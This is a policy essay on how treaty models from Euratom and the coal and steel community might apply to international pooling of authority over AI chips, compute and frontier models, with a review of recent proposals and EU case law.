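Under Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty, the Community owns the special fissile materials, such as enriched uranium, that anyone in a member state produces or imports, as long as they are subject to its safeguards. Natural uranium belongs to whoever buys it. A power station's owner has an unlimited right to use and consume enriched uranium it has lawfully acquired, so the Community's ownership makes little difference in daily business.

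Safeguards are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use. An operator must describe its plant to the Commission and keep records of how much material enters, leaves and remains. Inspectors compare these records with the material itself. They have a right of access at all times to the places, data and people they need. If an operator turns them away, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order.

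The Commission can also withdraw material from an operator or, together with the state concerned, put a plant under outside administration for up to four months. It used outside administration in 1990, after a German fuel plant accidentally exported nuclear material to the United States. The AI Act gives the Commission no comparable powers over a model provider's premises.

Article 84 excludes from these checks material that a state is specially processing for defence, and material that is in a military establishment after such processing. Because the Community owns only material under safeguards, it does not own the plutonium in French warheads. The Court went further in a 2005 judgment about a military reactor in London. It held that military installations fall outside the treaty, so the United Kingdom had not had to inform the Commission of its plans to decommission the reactor, according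 to InforMEA, a portal for environmental treaties.

### Can a state take its powers back?

The Euratom Treaty allowed the Council to confirm or replace the supply rules after seven years. That period ended on 31 December 1964, and the Council did neither. France concluded that the rules had lapsed. Its atomic energy commission imported plutonium from Canada and Italy, and 3,555 kg of slightly enriched uranium from West Germany, without involving the Agency.

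The Commission took France to court in 1971. France argued that uranium was now plentiful and that the other member states were applying the supply rules only as a formality. The Court ruled against France that December, holding that the member states had transferred real powers to a Community of unlimited duration and could get them back only through an express provision of the treaty. The rules would stay in force until the Council replaced them, even if a surplus made the Agency less necessary.

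A government joining a compute authority should therefore settle in advance how it can end the arrangement. The coal and steel treaty did this with a fixed fifty-year term. EUR-Lex's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* records that the treaty's quota power expired on 23 July 2002. A fixed term might suit compute better than Euratom's unlimited one, since nobody knows whether chips will still be scarce in ten years.

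Pooling also limits what states can agree with the rest of the world. In 1978 Belgium asked the European Court of Justice whether member states could join a planned convention on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage if the Community did not. The Court ruled that states acting alone would intrude on the Community's exclusive power over nuclear supply (*Nolēmums 1/78*, 1978, a Latvian translation of Ruling 1/78). It also read "safeguards" broadly enough to include physical protection, although the treaty's drafters had hardly considered terrorism.

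But the Community could not join alone either, because matters such as extradition still belonged to the states. The European Commission's *Participation Euratom in the International Convention* (1979) describes the "extensive bargaining" it took to let an organisation like Euratom join alongside its members. In Hansard's *Euratom Treaty*, a record of UK parliamentary debate, the energy secretary, Tony Benn, worried about what the ruling meant for the ownership of special fissile materials. A common authority over compute would raise similar questions if its members wanted to sign an agreement on chips with the United States.

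### Why chips resemble uranium more than weights do

People who want international control of AI usually take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model, and seldom either European treaty. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, makes the most developed case for treating compute as a controllable material. It argues that regulators can detect large clusters of chips, count the chips, deny people access to them and make use of a supply chain with very few companies. It also warns that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so control over chips may become less effective over time. Control over uranium has this problem to a much lesser degree.

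| | Fissile material | AI chips | Data-centre time | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an inspector count it? | Yes, with some measurement error | Yes, though smugglers can hide them | Yes, from reliable usage records | Only the copies that holders declare |
| Can a holder copy it? | No | No | No | Yes, within minutes |
| How many suppliers are there? | A few enrichment companies | One dominant designer and one leading manufacturer | Many, with three US companies leading in Europe | A few for restricted frontier models, many for open ones |
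| Where are they? | Europe, Russia, the United States and China | Mainly the United States and Taiwan | Partly in Europe, often under US ownership | Mainly the United States and China |
| Can civil and military use be separated? | Fairly well, by enrichment and processing | Hardly, since both can use the same chips | Only if the military has its own data centres | Hardly, since both can use the same file |

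The greatest difference between nuclear fuel and an AI model is that the model can be copied. If a French plant sends a kilogram of plutonium to Germany, France has one kilogram less, so inspectors can look for missing material by checking stocks against records. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds the weights on the right server still can't tell whether someone else has them too.

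The largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in about 11 minutes.

The military exclusion would also be harder to apply to AI. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to no more than 5%, while weapons use about 90%, so a state has to enrich reactor fuel further before using it in a bomb. Plutonium from reactors is a more difficult case. In a data centre, the same machines can be used to design medicines in one job and select military targets in the next. A compute treaty could exempt data centres that only the military uses, but governments would then have an incentive to move more of their computing there.

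### Which Euratom powers would work for AI?

**Accounting and inspection** would transfer best to AI. A treaty could require anyone with, say, more than 10,000 advanced chips to register them and report any sale, and inspectors could check serial numbers. Finding out what the chips had been used for would be much harder. Inspectors would need trustworthy records of each large computing job, and these could reveal a company's trade secrets. The authority would also miss some chips, because they are small and, unlike nuclear fuel, do not emit radiation.

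A right of option would be much more valuable for data-centre time than for chips, where it would be almost useless because Europe produces few of those used to train frontier models. An agency could have first claim on a tenth of the capacity of every large data centre in its member states, at the market price, and pass it on to hospitals or researchers. EuroHPC can allocate only computing time it already controls. Combined with a rule like Article 59, the option would also let Slovenia use data centres in Ireland during a shortage.

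The exclusive contracting right could apply to large chip orders. The agency could let companies negotiate for themselves but refuse a contract that made Europe too dependent on one supplier, as the Supply Agency did with uranium. It could not protect buyers from a US export ban or force Nvidia to sell. Small purchases would need an exemption so that a student renting one processor would not have to wait for approval. Euratom has a comparable exemption for small quantities used in research.

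Ownership is the Euratom power that would add least to joint control of chips. The coal and steel treaty shows that a common authority can ration a resource and fine its producers without taking companies' property. Taking ownership of chips would probably require compensation and discourage companies from building data centres in Europe.

Accounting, the right of option and ownership all fail for model weights because weights can be copied, and an agency that owned one copy would have no control over the others. Inspectors could still help before a model leaves its developer, for example by checking how well the company protects its servers and who has access to them. Once a thief has taken the weights or the developer has published them, a treaty could make possessing them a crime, but the police would have to search for copies without knowing how many existed.

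Access to a model that stays on its developer's servers is different, because the developer can cut off a user at any time. An agency could therefore have the exclusive right to conclude contracts for restricted models. A Spanish bank would negotiate its own terms, and the agency would refuse any deal that shut out competitors or smaller countries. This would prevent European users from undercutting one another, but developers could still refuse to serve any user.

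### Both needed a treaty of their own

The EU could not copy these powers through an ordinary regulation, because each Community got them from a dedicated treaty that every member ratified. The coal and steel treaty took effect only after all six signatories had deposited their ratifications. In 1952 the same six governments signed another treaty, for a European Defence Community with a common army. The French National Assembly refused to ratify it in 1954, which ended the project. Any EU state could likewise block a compute treaty among all 27 by refusing to ratify it.

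The EU also cannot apply Euratom to chips, since that treaty defines its materials by chemical element and isotope. A new treaty would need a definition that governments could update without renegotiating the treaty. Under Article 81 of the coal and steel treaty, the Council could add products to the lists of coal and steel by unanimous vote. Article 95 also allowed changes to the High Authority's powers if experience or new technology made them necessary. These changes needed a five-sixths majority in the Council, the Court's approval and three-quarters of the votes in the parliamentary assembly, but no new ratification. They could not alter the treaty's basic aims or the balance between the institutions.

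Chips become outdated within years, so a compute treaty would have even more use for such a procedure. Germany's Constitutional Court would probably examine it closely, because Germany is not allowed to let a European institution set the limits of its own powers. Updating a list of chips should be acceptable if governments agree unanimously. Using the same procedure to extend the authority from chips to models would be much harder to defend.

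## Could states pool authority by treaty outside the EU?

Any group of states can create a common authority by treaty and give it strong powers. A member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can demand an inspection of a site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. An AI treaty could give the common authority a similar right to enter data centres, or let a majority of governments decide which training runs may go ahead.

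A treaty binds only the states that join it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because the United States and China, among others, have signed but not ratified it. An AI treaty that required ratification by those two countries could be delayed just as long. Without that requirement it could take effect sooner, but it would not bind the countries where most frontier developers are based unless they joined.

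Governments also need approval at home. A US president normally needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and a company usually doesn't have to admit inspectors until a national law requires it. When Congress passed such a law for the chemical weapons treaty, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty gives members no such right.

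Most treaties also let members leave. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after building up its nuclear programme as a member. Withdrawal would be a worse problem for an AI treaty, because a departing state could keep a copy of any model weights it had received.

### What EU members may still sign

EU members have less freedom than other states to make AI treaties, because Article 3(2) TFEU reserves to the EU any agreement that could affect common EU rules. In 2014 the Court of Justice applied this principle to a planned convention on broadcasters' rights. EU governments wanted to negotiate alongside the Commission because EU law did not cover every point. The Court held that only the EU could negotiate because its rules already covered most of the field, whether or not the convention would contradict them.

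A treaty on testing commercial frontier models would overlap with the AI Act at least as much. France and Germany therefore could not, on their own, agree on a binding test with Japan. They could still join a treaty on purely military AI, which the Act does not cover, or found a joint laboratory with Japan, because the EU's research powers do not prevent member states from using their own.

Even when member states may act, Article 4(3) TEU requires them to cooperate loyally with the EU. In 2005 Sweden proposed on its own to add the chemical PFOS to a global treaty on pollutants while EU governments were still working out a common strategy. The Court ruled against Sweden in 2010, although the EU and its members shared competence over the environment. A member state that presented its own draft AI treaty while the EU was preparing a common position would risk a similar ruling.

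The main precedent for a separate treaty among EU states is *Pringle*. In February 2012 the 17 euro area countries signed a treaty creating the European Stability Mechanism, a rescue fund able to lend €500 billion. Thomas Pringle, an Irish member of parliament, argued that the treaty encroached on EU powers. The EU Court of Justice rejected his argument in November 2012. It held that the states had kept their power over economic policy and that the fund would not affect common EU rules. It also held that the states could give the Commission and the European Central Bank tasks under the treaty, because those tasks gave the two institutions no decision-making power and did not change their essential character.

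A group of EU states could use the same method to create a fund that rents compute, with the Commission checking applicants and negotiating prices. The fund could decide by majority. The European Stability Mechanism, for example, can act in an emergency with 85% of votes, weighted by contribution, although Germany, France and Italy can each veto a decision. But the states could not use such a treaty to let the AI Office ban models on new grounds. That would give the Commission a decision-making power it lacks under the EU treaties, in a field the AI Act already covers.

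A separate treaty can also take a long time. In 2011, the EU's Court rejected a first plan for a European patent court that would have included countries outside the EU, partly because the new court would have interpreted EU law in place of national courts. Twenty-five EU states signed a revised agreement in 2013. In 2020, Germany's constitutional court annulled the German approval law because too few members of parliament had voted for it, and the United Kingdom, which had ratified the agreement in 2018, withdrew. The patent court opened in June 2023.

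### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, produced the only binding international treaty on AI. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and its first signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, according to Irish Tech News. It had 21 signatories by mid-June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

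The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. France, Germany and Italy do not appear as separate signatories in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, as one would expect if the EU has exclusive competence. The database lists no date of entry into force beside the EU's ratification. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*.

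Governments that join the convention must make sure public authorities use AI in line with human rights, and must give people a way to challenge violations. For private companies, each government chooses between applying the convention's duties and taking "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option when it signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

Parties to the convention report to a joint conference, which can make recommendations but cannot inspect a laboratory, fine a company or overrule a government. A party can leave on roughly three months' notice, and national security activities fall outside the convention. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* adds that the convention covers AI systems in general and creates no duty specific to general-purpose models. Two parties could therefore both comply even if one required a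 safety test before a frontier model went on sale and the other placed no requirements on the same model.

### Four proposals that go further

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, combines the International AI Agency and the US-led training project with a Secure Chips Agreement. The agreement would keep advanced chips from states that fail the agency's safety standards.

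*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership without the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries that have AI researchers, data and computing infrastructure but cannot sustain frontier development alone.

| | AI agency | Chips agreement | US-led project | Bridge-power partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
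| What is pooled? | Safety standards and monitoring | Export policy for the most advanced AI chips | Money, chips, energy and expertise | Compute, researchers, data and money |
| Who decides? | Members, building on their safety institutes and AI summits | Participating states, using the agency's findings | Probably the US government, after consulting allies and companies | Appointed managers, with oversight by member states |
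| What do members gain? | Assurance about training elsewhere, and help with skills and compute | Permission to import large numbers of advanced chips | Some access to the models | Guaranteed access to the models |
| How is compliance checked? | Company documents and remote monitoring, later inspections | Chip registry, random audits and features built into chips | Risk assessments and tests, under US security rules | No procedure yet |
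| What if a member leaves? | It could lose chip imports under the chips agreement | It loses new chips until it complies again | It withdraws its contribution, on terms still to be agreed | No rule yet |

The AI agency would supervise companies and large data centres directly. Robert Trager and colleagues instead propose certifying whole jurisdictions, as aviation bodies do. Belfield would start with joint tests by national safety institutes and leave inspections until last. Between those stages, the agency could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be part of an undeclared training run, but the agency would not learn what the chip was computing.

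This gradual approach is politically sensible but slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 but had no model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s. The AI Act would make it hard for EU member states to join such an agency without the EU, and within the EU the agency would largely monitor rules that the AI Office already enforces.

### Chips as the price of membership

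The chips agreement would give governments a practical reason to accept inspections. Belfield notes that only a few countries make the most advanced chips and the equipment for them, and that companies must keep buying new generations to stay competitive. A state that broke the rules would keep its old chips but gradually fall behind.

The registry could begin with reports from the chip manufacturer TSMC and from Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later chips might contain a lock that opens only when several governments have approved a training run. This "multiparty control" would be an unusually strong form of pooling, because each government would hold a veto built into the hardware. The treaty would need a way to replace a departing member's key, or that member could still block everyone else's training.

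The United States briefly adopted a rule with a similar logic. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers and limited chip exports to most of them. Eighteen close partners, including Germany and the Netherlands, were exempt from the limits, but Poland and Portugal were not. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, just before companies had to comply. The episode shows how easily chip access can depend on one government's current policy, though a treaty might have lasted longer.

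The Netherlands, home of ASML, could not sign a binding chips agreement by itself, because trade policy belongs to the EU. The EU would have to join the agreement or authorise the Netherlands to sign it. If the agreement again treated Germany and Poland differently, Poland would have good reason to oppose it in the Council.

### Partners in an American project

Belfield compares the US-led project to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share costs but the United States leads. He considers voting options, including one vote per state and votes weighted by contribution, but expects the United States to keep the final decision. The computing clusters would be on US territory, under US security. Allies could raise objections or leave.

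Member countries could use the finished model through an interface, or licensed organisations in each country could receive the weights. Sharing the weights would give allies more independence, but would require monitoring to prevent copying. It would also make expulsion less effective. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019, after Turkey bought a Russian air defence system, and withheld the aircraft, but it could not have recovered an AI model that Turkey had already copied.

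Belfield ranks the allied project above private and national projects on legitimacy, safety and three other criteria, but second on security and last on feasibility. Most of its supposed advantages depend on allies having some influence, yet the United States would probably insist on a structure that gave them little.

### Could the bridge powers afford it?

The bridge-power partnership would share authority more equally. It would have a few core research sites, and rights would be linked to contributions. Abecassis and colleagues want managers to act quickly without waiting for every government to agree. They leave the details to the founding members, including whether to license the finished models, run them centrally or release them openly.

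A clear exit rule would matter most, because one large contributor could leave during construction and the others would be left with a half-built project. The treaty for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, offers a model. Its members could not leave for the first ten years, and one that leaves must still pay its share of the construction costs.

The blueprint's cost estimates start from two xAI projects. Training Grok 4 cost about $480 million, and the hardware for the cluster behind Grok 3 cost about $3 billion. Abecassis and colleagues assume that the cost of a leading training run grows 2.4-fold each year and that of a leading cluster 1.9-fold:

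| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The blueprint's cluster estimate already looks much too low. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put xAI's Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in September. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt site needed roughly $35 billion of Nvidia equipment. At that rate, the equipment for Colossus 2 would cost about $33 billion, nearly six times the estimate for 2026 and well above the one for 2028. Huang's figure may be high because Nvidia sells the equipment, and the site may use it for several projects at once, but even half that sum would be almost three times the 2026 estimate.

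The blueprint's compute assumptions have not held up either. It assumed that Europe would have five Gigafactories with more than 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. The seven now planned still have no sites and would open with less than half as many chips in total. The blueprint cited expected US spending of over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

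Abecassis and colleagues argue that better algorithms and a focus on reliability could make up for less compute, without claiming that bridge powers can match this spending. They point to the efficient models of DeepSeek and Mistral. Even a partnership that missed the frontier would train researchers and produce useful data. These are good reasons to build a laboratory that makes dependable models for hospitals or ministries, but they do not support the blueprint's central argument that members must reach the frontier to escape dependence and weakness.

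The partnership would still need American chips, as the blueprint's notes acknowledge. It could protect members from an order like the US suspension of model access in June 2026, but not from one that stopped chip deliveries. The blueprint's claim about talent is also weaker than it sounds. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who moved to American companies and may want to stay.

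### What twenty middle powers have in common

States without a frontier developer could agree on common rules for models instead of building their own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, an August 2026 study, describes the existing rules and proposals they would start from. Five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the EU up to 30 July for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They used AI software to propose many of the classifications and checked these against the original texts. Outside experts then reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

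The study identified 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 of them, or 22%, were in binding law. The EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions had none of their own. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six were binding, and only two of those applied to a model's developer, one in the EU and one in South Korea. (The study's summary omits the Korean one.) Eleven jurisdictions had bodies that could evaluate models, but only the EU's AI Office could act on the results.

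Governments may still have influence where they lack binding law. A Japanese expert told the study's researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The researchers also took much of their framework from the EU AI Act, so the comparison favours the EU. Still, a treaty cannot pool powers that most of its members have never given to any regulator.

Even the EU and South Korea, the two jurisdictions with the most similar rules, would have to agree on basic definitions. South Korea's strictest class covers models that reach a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, and also meet tests of how advanced and how risky they are. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP therefore faces the stricter EU duties but none of those for South Korea's strictest class.

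The twenty-jurisdiction study suggests agreeing on definitions first and giving existing evaluators' findings some legal effect, without waiting for a global deal on which capabilities to ban. A treaty could give those findings legal effect through government purchasing, which every state controls. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, for example, could each promise to stop buying a model if their joint tests found a serious danger, until the developer had fixed it. The developer would lose government customers in three countries at once, and none of them would need a new power to order a recall. EU members would have less freedom to join, because EU law also regulates public purchasing.

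### Can other regional organisations bind their members?

Several treaties outside the EU let states pool authority, at least on paper. The Andean Community's decisions apply directly in Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, and it has its own court. In OHADA, an organisation of 17 mostly French-speaking African states, common business laws override national ones, although ministers must adopt them unanimously. The West African organisation ECOWAS can also adopt directly applicable regulations.

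These powers depend on members staying. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025 after a dispute over military coups. Other regional organisations have less power. The Southeast Asian organisation ASEAN works by consensus, and its 2024 guide on AI is voluntary. The African Union mostly relies on treaties that each country must ratify. Its convention on cybersecurity and personal data, adopted in 2014, took effect only in 2023.

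The Andean Community could probably require public authorities in its four countries to buy only models that had passed a common test. Forcing a US developer to submit to such a test would be much harder, because the Community's market is far smaller than the EU's and it has no equivalent of the AI Office. It could instead recognise test results from a larger partner.

### Why would the United States or China share control?

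The United States has Nvidia and most of the leading developers, and China has their strongest challengers. Both countries have much to lose from a common authority and can already restrict others' access to their models. This is the main objection to every proposal that depends on the two countries. Belfield largely accepts it by proposing a US-led project that leaves decisions to the US government.

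Belfield replies that the United States also needs its allies. They supply chips, chipmaking machines, researchers and energy, and they could share costs that might become too large for companies. If the United States shut them out, they could start a rival project. But he doubts this threat is credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection. The argument about costs has also weakened, since four US companies were able to plan $725 billion of spending in one year without allied governments.

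A better reply is that the hosts fear losing control of AI, or an accident in each other's laboratories. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, according to the Indian news agency ANI. A company that slows down wants to know that its rivals are doing the same, but cannot inspect them itself. Governments have the same problem with each other, and a common inspectorate could help with both.

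Later that month, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Axios reported the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The two countries used different names for the talks, which the Chinese statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

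The agreement gives neither country any authority over the other's laboratories. Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the accord he signed with six technology companies on 29 September is voluntary. The objection therefore still applies to any power to stop a training run or ration chips.

The talks weaken the assumption that rivals cannot cooperate at all. Belfield expected an AI agency to consist of US allies without China, partly because of American concerns about espionage. Instead, the United States and China have taken the first steps, without the middle powers. Small steps have led to larger ones before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct emergency line in June 1963, signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later. But they had just come close to nuclear war over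 Cuba, and they could detect most large nuclear tests from a distance. The United States and China cannot detect a training run in an ordinary-looking data centre that way.

States without frontier developers could set up a joint testing body by treaty and let the United States and China join later. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit outside evaluators. Asking them to admit some from this body would be a much smaller request than asking Washington to give up control over chips.
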